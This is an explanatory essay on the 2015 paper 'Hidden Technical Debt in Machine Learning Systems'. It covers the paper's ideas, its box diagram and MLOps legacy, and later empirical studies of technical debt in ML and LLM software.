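# The legacy and criticism of "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems"

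## What the 2015 paper argued

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* is a 2015 paper by D. Sculley and nine colleagues at Google about the cost of maintaining machine learning software. They presented it at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. Machine learning software gets part of its behaviour from data. Engineers choose a type of model, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit past examples. A spam filter built this way needs no hand-written rules for what spam looks like. Sculley and colleagues argued that such systems are fairly quick and cheap to build but difficult and expensive to maintain, and that much of the maintenance cost goes unnoticed until it has grown.

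### Technical debt

The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the debt metaphor in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (1992), a short report on building software for managers of cash investments. He compared shipping a first version of code to taking out a loan, because it speeds up development. A prompt rewrite repays the loan, and the time programmers spend until then on code that is not quite right is the interest. Cunningham thought a little of this debt was useful, but warned that a lot of it could bring a whole engineering organisation to a standstill.

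Sculley and colleagues wrote that not all technical debt is bad, but all of it needs servicing. In ordinary software, developers usually service it by restructuring untidy code, deleting dead code, writing better tests and improving the documentation. The paper argued that machine learning systems have all the maintenance problems of ordinary code, plus others of their own that arise at the level of the whole system, where checks on the code miss them.

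Engineers keep large programs manageable by dividing them into parts, each with a stated job, so that someone can rework one part without touching the others. But people turn to machine learning exactly when they can't state the job in code without relying on outside data. A learned part therefore has no full specification, and its behaviour changes when the data changes. A compiler won't catch a change in what an input number means, because it checks only that the input is still a number.

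### Models that nobody can change alone

The best-known idea in the paper is entanglement, summed up as CACE, or "Changing Anything Changes Everything." A model combines many inputs, called features, and the weight that training gives each one depends on all the others. If a model uses features x₁ to xₙ and the typical values of x₁ change, the best weights for the remaining n − 1 features may change too. Adding or removing a feature can have the same effect. The principle also covers training settings, the choice of data and almost any other adjustment. The slogan overstates the argument, which is only that the other weights *may* change, but that possibility means engineers have to check the whole model after every small change.

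Splitting the work among several models and combining their outputs (an "ensemble") helps where a problem divides naturally. But ensembles often work because their models make different mistakes, so improving one model can make the combined output worse if its remaining mistakes are more like the other models'.

Correction cascades come from reusing a model for a slightly different problem. For example, a company with a spam filter for English mail may want one for its French office. It can get one quickly by training a small second model to correct the first filter's output. A third model may then correct the second. Each layer depends on the errors of the one below, and eventually no team can improve its own layer without making the whole system worse, which Sculley and colleagues call an "improvement deadlock". They prefer to give the original model extra features that distinguish the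 cases, or to build a separate model despite the extra work.

An undeclared consumer is a system that uses a model's output without the model's owners knowing. This happens easily because predictions end up in logs and shared files, and engineers working to a deadline use whatever signal is available. When the owners improve their model, they can break systems they didn't know depended on it. "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" suggests access restrictions and formal service agreements as a defence.

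### Signals that move and signals nobody needs

Data dependencies create the same problem for the model that receives a signal. A model relies on a signal that another system or team produces, and that signal is unstable if it changes over time, perhaps because it comes from another model that is retrained or because its owners upgrade it. Even an improvement to the signal can do harm, since the receiving model was fitted to the old errors. The paper proposes keeping a frozen, versioned copy of the signal and switching to a new version only after testing it. However, frozen copies go stale, and someone has to maintain several versions at once.

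Other signals add almost nothing to a model but still make it vulnerable when they change. In an interview that Weights & Biases published as *D. Sculley* (2022), Sculley described how they pile up. A hurried team puts in every feature it can think of and reaches an accuracy of 0.9. Twenty more features bring 0.92 and another twenty 0.93, and by then nobody knows which of them matter. In the paper's own example, a shop changes its product numbers and keeps both old and new numbers as features during the switch. A year later someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model fails because it still relied on them for some products.

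"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" recommends regular leave-one-feature-out tests to find features a model doesn't need. A team retrains the model without one feature, checks whether accuracy drops, then restores the feature and repeats the test with the next. The results need careful interpretation when two features carry the same information, because the model can do without either one but not both.

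### Feedback loops

Live models also help create the data they later learn from. In a direct feedback loop, a model that picks which ads to show will next train on clicks that only those ads could have received. Bandit algorithms, which try out options they know little about, are the correct solution in theory, but Sculley and colleagues doubted that they always scale to the number of choices in real problems. As less demanding alternatives, they suggested making some choices at random or shielding part of the data from the model's influence.

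Hidden feedback loops connect systems that share no code through their effects on the outside world. One system might choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews beside them, and a change in either alters what people click on in both. An earlier version of the paper had a neater example, quoted in a 2016 blog summary of that version. One component predicts how often readers will click on a headline, and a second component, an undeclared consumer of that prediction, starts using it to set the font size. Larger headlines attract more clicks, so the prediction rises and the font grows again.

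### Code, settings and a changing world

Some of the problems the paper lists are closer to ordinary software problems. One is glue code, which only moves data into and out of a general-purpose package. Sculley and colleagues thought a mature system might be 95% glue code and 5% learning code, and their diagram shows the learning code as a small box among much bigger ones. Glue code ties a system to the quirks of one package, which makes alternatives hard to try. They advised putting a common interface around each package, or sometimes writing a clean replacement.

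Experiments also leave unused code behind. Engineers often test an idea by adding a branch to the live code, and abandoned branches accumulate until nobody can test all the combinations (ten on/off branches already allow 1,024). The paper's example is the trading firm Knight Capital, whose system lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code. The authors don't say that this system used machine learning, so the case supports little more than a general warning about dead code.

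Configuration debt arises from settings that are numerous, poorly checked and easy to get wrong. In the paper's examples, one feature has wrong records from 14 to 17 September, another doesn't exist before 7 October, and a third can't be used with a fourth because the two together would be too slow. In a mature system, the lines of configuration can far outnumber the lines of ordinary code. Sculley and colleagues wanted engineers to review settings as carefully as code, with tools that show the difference between two configurations and detect unused settings.

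"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" also warns against fixed thresholds. A team may decide by hand that mail scoring above 0.8 is spam, but when the model retrains on new data, its scores can shift so that 0.8 no longer marks the same boundary. It is safer to have the system relearn the threshold from data kept out of training.

Because the world keeps changing, tests before launch aren't enough, so "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" proposed monitoring live behaviour. The prediction-bias check compares the distribution of predicted labels with that of observed labels, which should be the same. Action limits cap what a system may do, such as how many bids it places or how many messages it marks as spam, and call in a person when it hits the cap. The paper also recommended that alarms from upstream data sources reach the teams that depend on them.

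### An illustration: the doubled click rate

The following example uses invented numbers. It expands on the paper's remark about a model fitted to a mis-calibrated signal, meaning one that is systematically too high or too low.

McMahan, Holt and colleagues explained in *Ad Click Prediction* (2013) that Google's search advertising auction combined advertisers' bids with an estimate of the probability that a user would click on each ad. The auction determined which ads appeared, in what order and at what price, so a wrong estimate could cost money.

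Suppose the true click rate for a group of ads is 4%, but an upstream team supplies a signal that puts it at 2%. A downstream model trained on this signal and the real clicks learns to double the signal, so its predictions are correct. When the upstream team later corrects the signal to 4%, the downstream model still doubles it and predicts 8%.

| Stage | Upstream signal | Learned multiplier | Prediction | Observed rate |
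|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 2% | 2 | 4% | 4% |
| After the correction | 4% | 2 | 8% | 4% |
| After the downstream model retrains | 4% | 1 | 4% | 4% |

The fault lies in an unstable data dependency. No code has failed, and the upstream team has done good work. This is entanglement in its simplest form, because improving the signal made the downstream model worse. The learned doubling also behaves like a one-step correction cascade, since the upstream team can't improve its signal without harming the model built on it. If that team didn't know about the downstream model, the model was an undeclared consumer, and nobody knew to send a warning.

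Comparing predicted with observed clicks exposes the fault quickly, because over 100,000 showings the model predicts 8,000 clicks and users make about 4,000. The check does not reveal the weakness before the correction, when predicted and observed clicks are both 4,000. A versioned copy would have prevented the damage, because the downstream model would have kept reading 2% until its owners had tested the new signal.

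The check can also miss a fault that affects few cases. If these ads make up 5% of traffic, and the model is right about the other 95%, which also have a 4% click rate, the overall prediction is 4.2%, close enough to the actual 4% to overlook. Sculley and colleagues therefore advised breaking the comparison down by category, and they conceded that a useless model that always predicts the average would pass the overall test. *On the Factory Floor* (2022), a Google paper on predicting ad clicks, notes that ordinary training tends to remove bias on average while leaving it in individual predictions, and that ad pricing needs the individual predictions to be right.

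### Where the claims came from

Sculley, Holt and six colleagues first presented a shorter version of the paper, *Machine Learning: The High Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt* (2014), at a NIPS workshop in Montreal on software engineering for machine learning. A blogger was already recommending it in *Machine Learning in Practice* on 30 December 2014, adding that nobody should expect a new model from it. The trade site KDnuggets called it a position paper in *The High Cost of Maintaining Machine Learning Systems* (2015).

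That label also fits the 2015 version, which reports experience and contains no dataset or experiment. Seven of its ten authors had also worked on *Ad Click Prediction*, which describes models with billions of coefficients making many billions of predictions a day. Sculley, who led some of Google's click-prediction systems, said in the 2022 interview that these had been in use for more than a decade by 2015, so the team had seen long-term effects that few others could see.

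But the earlier ads paper by McMahan and colleagues reported measurements. For instance, giving each feature its own learning rate cut one measure of error by 11.2%. The 2015 paper has no comparable results. It even omits two rough quantities that the 2016 summary quotes from the workshop version. A feature-management tool let one Google team safely delete thousands of lines of code a quarter, and a clean-up removed tens of thousands of lines of unused experimental code. Confidentiality may partly explain the omissions. When the interviewer asked for specific incidents, Sculley declined to "tell any tales out of school" and offered cases that "you can imagine".

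The evidence is testimony from well-placed engineers at one company. It is good evidence that these failures happen, but it can't establish how often they happen or what they cost. "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" acknowledges that the debt metaphor doesn't provide a metric.

### The reviewers

Sculley recalled in 2022 that the paper got "a full poker hand straight of review scores", from the highest possible to the lowest. The reviews published by NeurIPS include four reports without scores, so they can't confirm that spread, but the reviewers' written opinions differ. In their reply, the authors refer to six reviewers. Three had questioned whether the paper belonged at the conference, and three had thought the topic valuable.

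One skeptical reviewer found the paper thought-provoking but closer to a systems paper than to anything in the call for papers. The reviewer asked for more empirical evidence and complained that the solutions were very high-level. Another saw no technical or empirical contribution, and wanted case studies of real systems and some ranking of the problems instead of a list.

Reviewers who supported acceptance did so largely because they had seen the problems themselves. One, a researcher and practitioner, had met nearly all the pitfalls and predicted that people would cite the paper often and use it even more often. Another had moved from a university to industry two years earlier and had seen the same problems firsthand. This reviewer wrote that hardly any papers of this kind existed, although most large companies that make decisions from data were running such systems. These reports add a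 little independent support for the paper's claims, but they too are testimony.

In reply, the authors argued that NIPS was the right place for the paper because research presented there had so much influence on working systems, and they noted that the conference had "Systems" in its name. They agreed that case studies and more evidence would strengthen the paper. They said the eight-page limit forced them to choose between breadth and depth, and they gave priority to breadth because they were the first to treat the subject in detail. They had no clean solution for entanglement.

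The final version still has no case studies. By Sculley's account, the organisers accepted it mostly because the authors were passionate and people might disagree with them, so they should "come and hash it out". Sculley and colleagues did so at a poster session.

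## The box diagram and its part in MLOps

The only figure in "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" is a diagram of ten boxes. The small black box in the middle, labelled "ML Code", is the part of a system that learns or predicts. The nine larger boxes around it represent configuration, data collection, feature extraction, data verification, machine resource management, analysis tools, process management tools, serving infrastructure (which delivers a trained model's predictions to users) and monitoring. According to the caption, ML code makes up only a small fraction of real systems, and the infrastructure around it is "vast and complex".

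The diagram became a standard picture in MLOps, the practice of building, deploying, monitoring and maintaining machine learning models in live use. But Sculley and colleagues gave the boxes no scale and reported no measurements to support them. In the accompanying text, they claimed that only a "tiny fraction" of the code in many systems does any learning or prediction, and they described much of the rest as "plumbing".

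### How a guess became a statistic

The well-known 5% figure comes from a separate passage about glue code, where Sculley and colleagues wrote that a mature system "might" contain so little learning code. They were conjecturing about systems built around generic packages. The figure doesn't quite match the diagram, which includes components such as monitoring that do much more than move data in and out of a package.

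Later accounts dropped the qualifications. *Production ML systems*, a page in Google's online machine learning course, puts the model code at "often" 5% or less of the total codebase and adds that this is not a misprint. An older version of the page applied the figure to the ML box itself. Google updated the page in October 2024 and kept the claim. ZenML (2020), a company that makes MLOps tools, cited the paper and then described machine learning as only a fraction of the *work* in a successful project. That is a different claim, because a few lines of model code can take months to get right.

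### Lines of code

Machine learning code has a much larger share than 5% in published counts. *A Large-Scale Study of Model Integration in ML-Enabled Software Systems* (2024) measured files and functions in three kinds of open-source project: applied systems, which use machine learning to provide a feature; tools, which help developers build other systems; and conceptual projects, which demonstrate a possible application.

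| Kind of project | ML share of files | ML share of functions |
|---|---|---|
| Applied systems | 31% | 24% |
| Tools | 35% | 29% |
| Conceptual projects | 50% | 38% |

The applied systems are closest to what Sculley and colleagues had in mind, and they have the lowest share of machine learning code. The share also drops when smaller units are counted, perhaps because files with some machine learning code also contain other code. Counting lines might give an even lower share.

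*Understanding the Complexity and Its Impact on Testing in ML-Enabled Systems* (2023) did count lines, but only in Rasa, an open-source framework for building chatbots. Code that defines or uses models came to 3,365 lines, about a third of the code the study classified. Data processing made up 57% and rules 9%. The study left out general utility code, and including it could change these shares considerably. For model code to be only 5% of Rasa, Rasa would need 67,300 lines in total, about 57,000 more than the study classified.

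The machine learning share also depends on what researchers count as part of the system. Serving and monitoring often run as separate services, and leaving them out makes the share look bigger. Rasa's learning components rely on outside libraries, and leaving those out makes it look smaller. Neither study covers Google's internal systems, so the counts don't refute the conjecture about them, but they make 5% a poor rule of thumb for the code in an ordinary project's own repository.

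### Computing time

Computing time is a different measure from the amount of code, since a short training script can keep thousands of processors busy. Google's evidence on computing time is closer to the diagram's general point. In *Production Machine Learning Pipelines*, Xin, Miao and colleagues (2021) analysed 3,000 pipelines on TFX (TensorFlow Extended), Google's platform for machine learning in live products. A pipeline is a chain of programs that typically imports data, checks it, trains a model and passes the model on for use.

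Over four months these pipelines trained more than 450,000 models. Training took only 20% of the computing time, even though about 60% of the models were deep neural networks, which usually need a lot of computation. The other 80% went to other steps, such as analysing and validating data. The pipelines updated their models seven times a day on average, and only about one retraining in four produced a model that went into use.

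Xin and colleagues included only pipelines that had trained and deployed at least one model, so projects that never got that far are missing. The pipelines end when they hand a model to a serving system, so the 20% is a share of the computation used to produce models and excludes the computation used to answer users' requests.

Even within a training job, much of the computing goes to handling data rather than learning. In *tf.data*, Murray, Klimovic and colleagues (2021) examined millions of training jobs that Google ran in one month. They found that 30% of the compute time went on ingesting data, which means reading it, transforming it and feeding it to the processors that train the model. This figure excludes any preparation that engineers ran beforehand. The share varied widely between jobs, and only a fifth of them spent more than a third of their compute time on ingestion.

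If the same 30% applied to the TFX pipelines, fitting the models would account for 14% of their computing time (70% of 20%). This is a rough illustration, because the two studies covered different sets of jobs and measured computing time differently.

Both results come from one company and predate the boom in large language models. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that most of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending went to research and experiments, and much less to the final training runs of released models. Many experiments are training runs, so this estimate isn't comparable with the 20% at Google, but it suggests that the older split may no longer hold at companies that develop large models.

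### Causes of failure

Papasian and Underwood (2020), in *How ML Breaks*, studied outages in one of Google's largest and oldest machine learning pipelines. They classified each outage by whether machine learning caused it and whether it occurred because the system was distributed across many machines. Most of the outages were not specific to machine learning and had more to do with the distributed design.

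The counts come from Chip Huyen's Stanford course notes, *Data distribution shifts and monitoring* (2022), which report 96 failures, 60 of them with causes not directly related to machine learning, leaving 37.5% that were. McGlohon, another Google engineer, gave slightly different numbers for the same study in the talk *Demystifying ML in Production* (2021), with 30% of outages "inherent to ML" and 40% "inherent to distributed systems". "Inherent" may be stricter than "related", which could explain the gap. In both versions, most of the outages had ordinary software causes.

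This supports the diagram, since most of the failures were in the boxes around the model. Underwood (2021), in *SRE for ML*, accordingly described a machine learning platform as "(Almost) Just another distributed system". But the result fits poorly with the rest of the 2015 paper, which was mainly about problems that ordinary software does not have. If most outages come from overloaded servers and faulty releases, a team might benefit more from hiring good systems engineers than from studying entanglement.

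The first of two good replies concerns how the failures were classified. Huyen's examples of failures outside machine learning include data from several sources being joined incorrectly. Sculley and colleagues saw tangled data preparation, which they called a "pipeline jungle", as a typical debt of machine learning systems, so they could have classified some of the same outages as machine learning failures.

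The second reply is that a study of outages covers only the failures people noticed. Huyen explains in her notes that users can easily spot a translation service that stops responding, but one that returns wrong translations may continue because they can't tell. The doubled click rate in the earlier example would not have caused an outage either. Underwood (2021), in *ML Outage Fable*, warned that model quality is so hard to monitor that many incidents are "detected first in public". The Google tally therefore probably undercounts the hidden faults that most worried Sculley and colleagues. It also gives every outage the same weight, however much harm it did.

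Sculley and Underwood later wrote an O'Reilly book with three other engineers, and its *Chapter 1. Introduction* combines the two views. They write that training pipelines have all the reliability problems of other data pipelines "plus a few ML-specific ones". Their list of common failures includes missing data, badly formatted data, wrong settings and broken hardware.

A more recent study from Meta, *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2025), examined job failures in two large computing clusters. Small jobs were far more common, but large jobs were the most vulnerable to failure, so hardware and scheduling are a pressing concern for anyone training big models. Because the study is about infrastructure, it can't be used to update Google's split between machine learning and other causes.

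### Influence and mere citation

In *Nitpicking Machine Learning Technical Debt*, McAteer (2020) counted 25 papers that had cited the 2015 paper in the previous 75 days, but he didn't name the index he used. He also suspected that some authors were citing anything containing the phrase "machine learning technical debt". A citation count includes both those authors and people whose work the paper changed, so reuse of the paper's content and statements from the people involved are better evidence of its influence.

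The most direct successor is *The ML Test Score* (2017) by Breck, Cai and colleagues at Google, with Sculley as a co-author. It turns advice like the 2015 paper's into 28 tests, seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and recording the result, and a full point if the test runs automatically and regularly. The final score is the lowest of the four group totals.

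Suppose a team scores 5 for data, 4 for model development and 3.5 for infrastructure, but its only monitoring test is run by hand. Its final score is 0.5, the lowest of the four totals, so excellent data tests can't make up for poor monitoring. The 2015 paper had no metric for debt. The score partly fills that gap, though it measures a team's precautions and not how much extra work its shortcuts will eventually cause.

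The paper's influence on TFX is less certain. Product teams across Google use TFX, and other large organisations adopted it after Google released the code. Its pipelines can include steps for data validation, pre-processing and model validation, so it covers several of the boxes. But the engineers who built it also worked at Google, with the same kinds of systems the paper describes, and could have arrived at a similar design without the paper.

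Google Cloud's customer guide *MLOps* adapts the 2015 figure, labels it as an adaptation, and reproduces the caption almost word for word. Its diagram has ten boxes around the ML code instead of nine. It drops feature extraction, adds automation and "testing and debugging", and expands process management to include metadata (records of which data and settings produced each model). The guide uses the diagram to argue for automating training, testing and deployment, then explains how to do it. Google last reviewed the guide in August 2024, and it applies mainly to systems that make predictions, not those that generate text or images.

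The diagram also reached university teaching. Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) reproduces it in course slides on MLOps infrastructure.

The strongest statement of the paper's commercial influence comes from Lukas Biewald, whose company, Weights & Biases, sells tools for machine learning developers. In a 2022 podcast interview with Sculley, published by the company, Biewald said the paper had "inspired so many people, including myself" to start companies that make such tools. He named the 2014 workshop version, although he and Sculley then discussed it as the 2015 paper.

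Biewald's statement is first-hand evidence of why he started his company. It is weaker evidence about the "many people", whom he didn't name, and he made it while introducing a guest. Tool companies also have a commercial reason to like the diagram, because they sell tools for the work in its large boxes. None of this shows that MLOps would have developed differently without the paper, since many companies were running into the same problems.

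### Which advice had dated

McAteer, who had worked at start-ups and at Google, thought people who cited the paper so often should know which parts were out of date. He went through it section by section and offered 25 practices for 2020.

He found the biggest changes in the tools. Developers could now track versions of their data with programs such as DVC, much as they did with code. Cloud companies offered ways to trace data dependencies, so he judged the paper had been right to be optimistic on that point. He considered configuration debt boring but easy to fix by keeping all the settings in one place.

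McAteer was harsher about the advice on feedback loops. "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" recommended bandit algorithms in theory but added that they may not scale. He called this advice useless because technical debt builds up fastest in large systems. He also disagreed with the advice to mix researchers and engineers in the same teams. In his experience, a few engineers end up reporting to two directors, lack the authority to change anything, and burn out.

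The criticism of bandits is fair but incomplete, because it omits the less demanding alternatives that the paper suggested. McAteer also wrongly says that the paper contains a table of nine ordinary programming faults, such as "spaghetti code".

Most of the original advice survives in McAteer's review, and this is the best reply to the review as a whole. He still tells readers to restrict access to model outputs, remove old experiments, compare predicted with observed labels and limit what a system can do on its own. He thought the lack of good standard abstractions had got much worse since 2015. So his review mostly shows that recommendations of particular software age quickly while the problems remain. His own advice against using PyTorch in production has also aged, as PyTorch is now a standard choice there. Five years after his review, Murphy and Underwood were still describing open problems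 in an article called *Unsolved Problems in MLOps*.

### Whether a small firm needs every box

The caption describes the surrounding infrastructure as "required", which is debatable for companies much smaller than Google. In *You Do Not Need a Bigger Boat* (2021), a paper about recommender systems at what he called "reasonable scale", Jacopo Tagliabue argued against copying the largest technology companies. He proposed combining open-source tools with "serverless" cloud services, where the provider manages the servers. He said this design could process terabytes of data with little infrastructure work.

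Google Cloud partly agrees. Its guidance accepts that a manual process may be enough when a company rarely changes or retrains its models, and it treats a feature store (a shared library of model inputs) as optional. A company that updates one sales forecast every few months has little use for a system designed to retrain models seven times a day.

According to the CMU slides, competing suppliers now offer much of the infrastructure in the diagram. A small firm that uses these services has much less to build, but it still has to connect them and adapt when a supplier changes something. The paper's warning about glue code also applies, because a system fitted closely to one supplier's product is hard to move to another.

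Small firms also can't safely skip monitoring. Huyen's notes describe a company that hired consultants to build a model for predicting how much of each grocery item it would need the following week. The work took six months, and the company was very happy with the result. A year later, the model was ordering too much of some items, which expired, and the company lost sales because it ordered too little of others. Staff corrected the predictions by hand until they became too poor to use. The company then had to choose between paying the same consultants again, paying new ones even more, and hiring its own team. It could have managed without most of Google's infrastructure, but it still needed someone to check the forecasts against sales and retrain the model when they became inaccurate.

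## Whether machine learning software carries more technical debt

The 2015 paper argued that machine learning (ML) systems have all the usual maintenance problems of software plus extra ones. If so, they should carry more technical debt than other software. Testing that requires a way to measure debt, which the metaphor doesn't provide. Sculley and colleagues warned against judging debt by a team's speed, because teams often build up debt by moving quickly.

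"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" offers questions to help a team assess its technical debt. How easily could the team test a completely new algorithm at full scale? How far do its chains of data dependencies reach? How precisely can it measure the effect of a change? Does improving one model make others worse? How quickly can a new colleague get up to speed? A team can learn a lot about its own system this way, but the answers don't produce a number that researchers could compare across hundreds of projects.

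### Counting what programmers admit

Researchers have mostly measured technical debt by counting code comments in which programmers admit to a shortcut, such as "TODO: fix this properly". Potdar and Shihab named this self-admitted technical debt (SATD) in 2014. It's convenient to study because open-source projects publish their comments along with the date of every change.

Reading a million comments by hand is impractical, so most of these studies use the same program, SATD Detector. Its developers trained it on labelled comments from eight software projects to recognize words that tend to signal an admission of technical debt. It can therefore catch a comment like "300 iterations seems good enough but you can certainly train longer", which a search for "TODO" would miss.

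In *23 Shades of Self-Admitted Technical Debt* (2022), OBrien, Biswas and colleagues tested the detector on 1,255 comments from ML projects, 35 of which they had judged to be admissions of debt. Its precision, the share of flagged comments that really admit debt, was 82.6%. Its recall, the share of real admissions that it finds, was 54.2%. These figures work out to 23 flagged comments, 19 of them correct, which means the detector missed 16 of the 35 admissions.

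Researchers study timing with survival analysis, which can handle histories of different lengths. Suppose they follow 100 files and 10 gain an admission on day 5, so 90% are still clean. The recorded histories of another 40 files then end, so those files count toward the first 90% but not toward later figures. On day 30, 5 of the remaining 50 gain an admission, so 90% of those stay clean. The estimated chance of a file staying clean past day 30 is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

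### Twice the rate of admissions

In *An Empirical Study of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Machine Learning Software*, Bhatia, Khomh and colleagues (2023) examined whether the problems described in the 2015 paper are common in real projects. They compared 318 Python ML projects on GitHub with 318 other Python projects, leaving out software libraries and trying to exclude toy projects. In their 2025 revision, the detector flagged 1.87% of comments in the ML projects as admitting technical debt, compared with 0.93% in the others, a ratio of 2.02.

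The researchers pooled the comments from all the ML projects and, separately, those from all the other projects. They drew 424,248 comments at random from each pool, repeated this 1,000 times and took the median percentage, which inevitably comes out close to the pooled rate. Projects with many comments therefore count for more, and the repeated draws can't show how much the result depends on which projects were in the sample. The abstract describes this as a comparison of median percentages, which sounds as if the typical ML project had twice the rate of the typical other project, although the method doesn't compare typical projects.

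The result doesn't depend much on how many comments programmers wrote. ML files had about 21 comments each and other files about 23, so ML files still had about 1.8 times as many admissions of debt per file. But rates also varied within machine learning, from 1.6% in audio projects to 3.2% in self-driving car projects, as big a difference as that between ML and other software.

Bhatia and colleagues considered simpler explanations for the gap. Complexity didn't explain it, because the ML files were less complex. Churn (the amount of code added, changed or deleted) was much higher in the ML projects, and higher still in ML files that contained admissions of debt. The researchers still concluded that the gap persists after controlling for churn. However, they compared churn between the two groups without comparing ML projects to other projects with similar churn, so constant rewriting could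 well be the cause. That would be consistent with the 2015 paper, which also described how experimentation leaves unused code behind.

Some of the comments weren't written by ML programmers. At least three of the examples printed by Bhatia and colleagues link to copies of pip and setuptools, Python's ordinary installation tools, that someone had saved inside a project. OBrien and colleagues removed the comments in such folders from their own data, 16,779 of 85,599, or about a fifth. The effect on the ratio is unknown, since the non-ML projects may contain copies too.

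The study supports the 2015 paper best on configuration debt. Bhatia and colleagues read 611 of the flagged ML comments and discarded about 40% as false, empty or unclear. Of the rest, 12% concerned uncertain or badly managed settings, a category missing from the earlier list they used, which was made for ordinary software. The largest group, at 36%, concerned unfinished or inadequate features, which some researchers don't count as technical debt.

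### How early it appears and how long it lasts

According to Bhatia and colleagues, the median admission of technical debt appeared after 10 days in ML projects and 1,405 days in other projects. ML programmers also seemed to remove it sooner, after a median of 1.1 years compared with 4.1.

The removal times are misleading. According to the survival curves in the same study, an ML admission has an 89% chance of still being there after two years. That would be impossible if half of all admissions disappeared within 1.1 years, so the medians must cover only the admissions that programmers eventually removed. A young project also can't contain a removal that took four years. The median ML project had existed for 1.15 years and the median other project for 4.16, almost exactly the two removal times. Bhatia and colleagues mention project age as a possible explanation. They also found that 52% of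 ML removals happened when someone deleted the whole file, which may have had nothing to do with repaying debt.

The survival curves are better evidence that debt arrives early, because they account for files with short histories. After a year, an ML file had a 36% chance of still having no admitted debt, compared with about 90% for other files.

### The 2026 replication

*Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) repeated the comparison and added software built for or around large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind ChatGPT. It used 159 projects of each type. The ML projects were randomly selected from Bhatia and colleagues' set, and the LLM projects dated from after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

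| Measure | LLM | ML | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments flagged as admissions | 3.95% | 4.10% | 3.23% |
| Median days before a project's first admission | 492 | 204 | 1,005 |
| Median days an admission lasted | 553 | 401 | 776 |
| Admissions later removed | 49.1% | 53.9% | 55.8% |
| First admission in a file later removed | 4.2% | 2.8% | 4.2% |

Selvanayagam and colleagues expected LLM software to have substantially more debt than other ML software, but it didn't. They concluded that LLM projects start clean and then accumulate debt that is hard to remove, and that the first shortcut in a file is nearly permanent.

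The timing figures are too inconsistent to support that. The median LLM file reportedly went 1,144 days before its first admission of debt, but the researchers finished collecting data in early November 2025, about 1,100 days after the start of November 2022. Either some of the projects are older than described or the figure is wrong.

The two removal rates also conflict. In the non-ML projects, the researchers counted 14,805 admissions across 10,359 files. If programmers removed only 432 of the first admissions in those files, 9,927 remained. That is 67% of all admissions, so programmers can't also have removed 55.8% of them. The researchers must have calculated the two rates on different bases, so comparing them provides little evidence about whether early shortcuts are especially permanent.

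The replication also found debt at different stages of development. Of the 279 ML comments that Bhatia and colleagues could assign to a stage, 40% concerned building the model, 33% preparing data and only 10% deployment. In the LLM projects, 30% concerned deployment and monitoring, 23% the initial training of models and 10% data preparation. The difference may reflect the choice of projects as much as the technology, since 101 of the 159 LLM projects were tools or infrastructure, including software for running models.

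### Why the gap seemed to shrink

ML software had twice the rate of other software in the original study but only 1.27 times the rate in the replication. Selvanayagam and colleagues suggest that the ratio fell because AI development has matured. Both studies pooled comments, so the difference between their results isn't due to how they calculated the ratio.

However, both rates rose, the ML rate from 1.87% to 4.10% and the rate for other software from 0.93% to 3.23%. The gap narrowed because the rate for other software more than tripled. Better ML practice can't explain that increase, but a change in the sample might. The original non-ML projects averaged about 4,700 comments each, while the new ones averaged 760, so they were probably quite different kinds of project.

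The measured rate seems to depend heavily on the method and sample. Bhatia and colleagues cite an earlier study of ordinary Java projects that found admissions in only 0.3% of comments, less than a tenth of the replication's rate for ordinary Python projects. In *PromptDebt*, Aljohani and Do (2025) discarded duplicates, licence notices and other irrelevant comments and found a rate of 1.77% for LLM software, less than half the replication's rate. These differences are larger than the gap the researchers were trying to measure.

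The replication's gap almost disappears when measured over the files' whole history. In ML software, 53.4% of files contained an admission at some point, compared with 50.8% in other software and 45.7% in LLM software.

False positives could remove the gap entirely. When Selvanayagam and colleagues checked 377 flagged LLM comments by hand, 166 of them (44%) weren't admissions. They made no such check of the ML or non-ML comments. Suppose the detector misses the same share of real admissions in both, but has a precision of 80% on ordinary software and 63% on ML software:

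- Other software: 3.23% × 0.80 = 2.58%
- ML software: 4.10% × 0.63 = 2.58%

The true rates would then be equal. The same holds whenever precision on ML code is about 79% of precision on other code (3.23 ÷ 4.10). A difference that large is plausible, because the two hand checks of AI-related code gave precisions as far apart as 56% and 83%.

False positives alone can't explain the whole twofold gap in the original study. At least 60% of the flagged ML comments that Bhatia and colleagues read did admit debt, which gives a true rate of about 1.12%. The rate in the other projects would be only 0.93% even if every flagged comment there was real. The detector also missed many ML comments that admitted debt, so the gap could be larger than it looks. The original study gives moderate evidence that its ML projects contained more admitted debt, but the replication adds little support for a general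 rule.

### What other methods found

In *An empirical study of refactorings and technical debt in Machine Learning systems*, Tang, Khatchadourian and colleagues (2020) studied what programmers refactored, meaning what they reorganised without changing what the code does. They examined 327 code changes by hand from 26 projects with 4.2 million lines of code. Duplication was a major theme, especially in settings and in the code that defines models, which programmers also refactored most.

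Duplicated code appears far less common when debt is counted from comments. OBrien and colleagues classified 856 comments admitting technical debt from a collection of 2,641 ML projects, and duplicated code accounted for only 2 of the 556 ML-specific labels they assigned. The projects differed, but people who copy and paste code also rarely leave a comment saying so. Counting comments can therefore miss a common problem even when it is plainly visible in the code.

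*PromptDebt* looked at files that use commercial LLMs, where prompts (the instructions sent to the model) are a new thing to maintain. In a sample of 998 flagged comments, 66 were about prompts, such as "TODO: refine the prompt template". Another 115 concerned model settings, LLM frameworks, running costs or further training. The other 82% had no LLM-specific label. Files using OpenAI's models had a slightly below-average rate of admissions. They contained 54% of the admissions, a figure Aljohani and Do stress, but 58% of all the comments.

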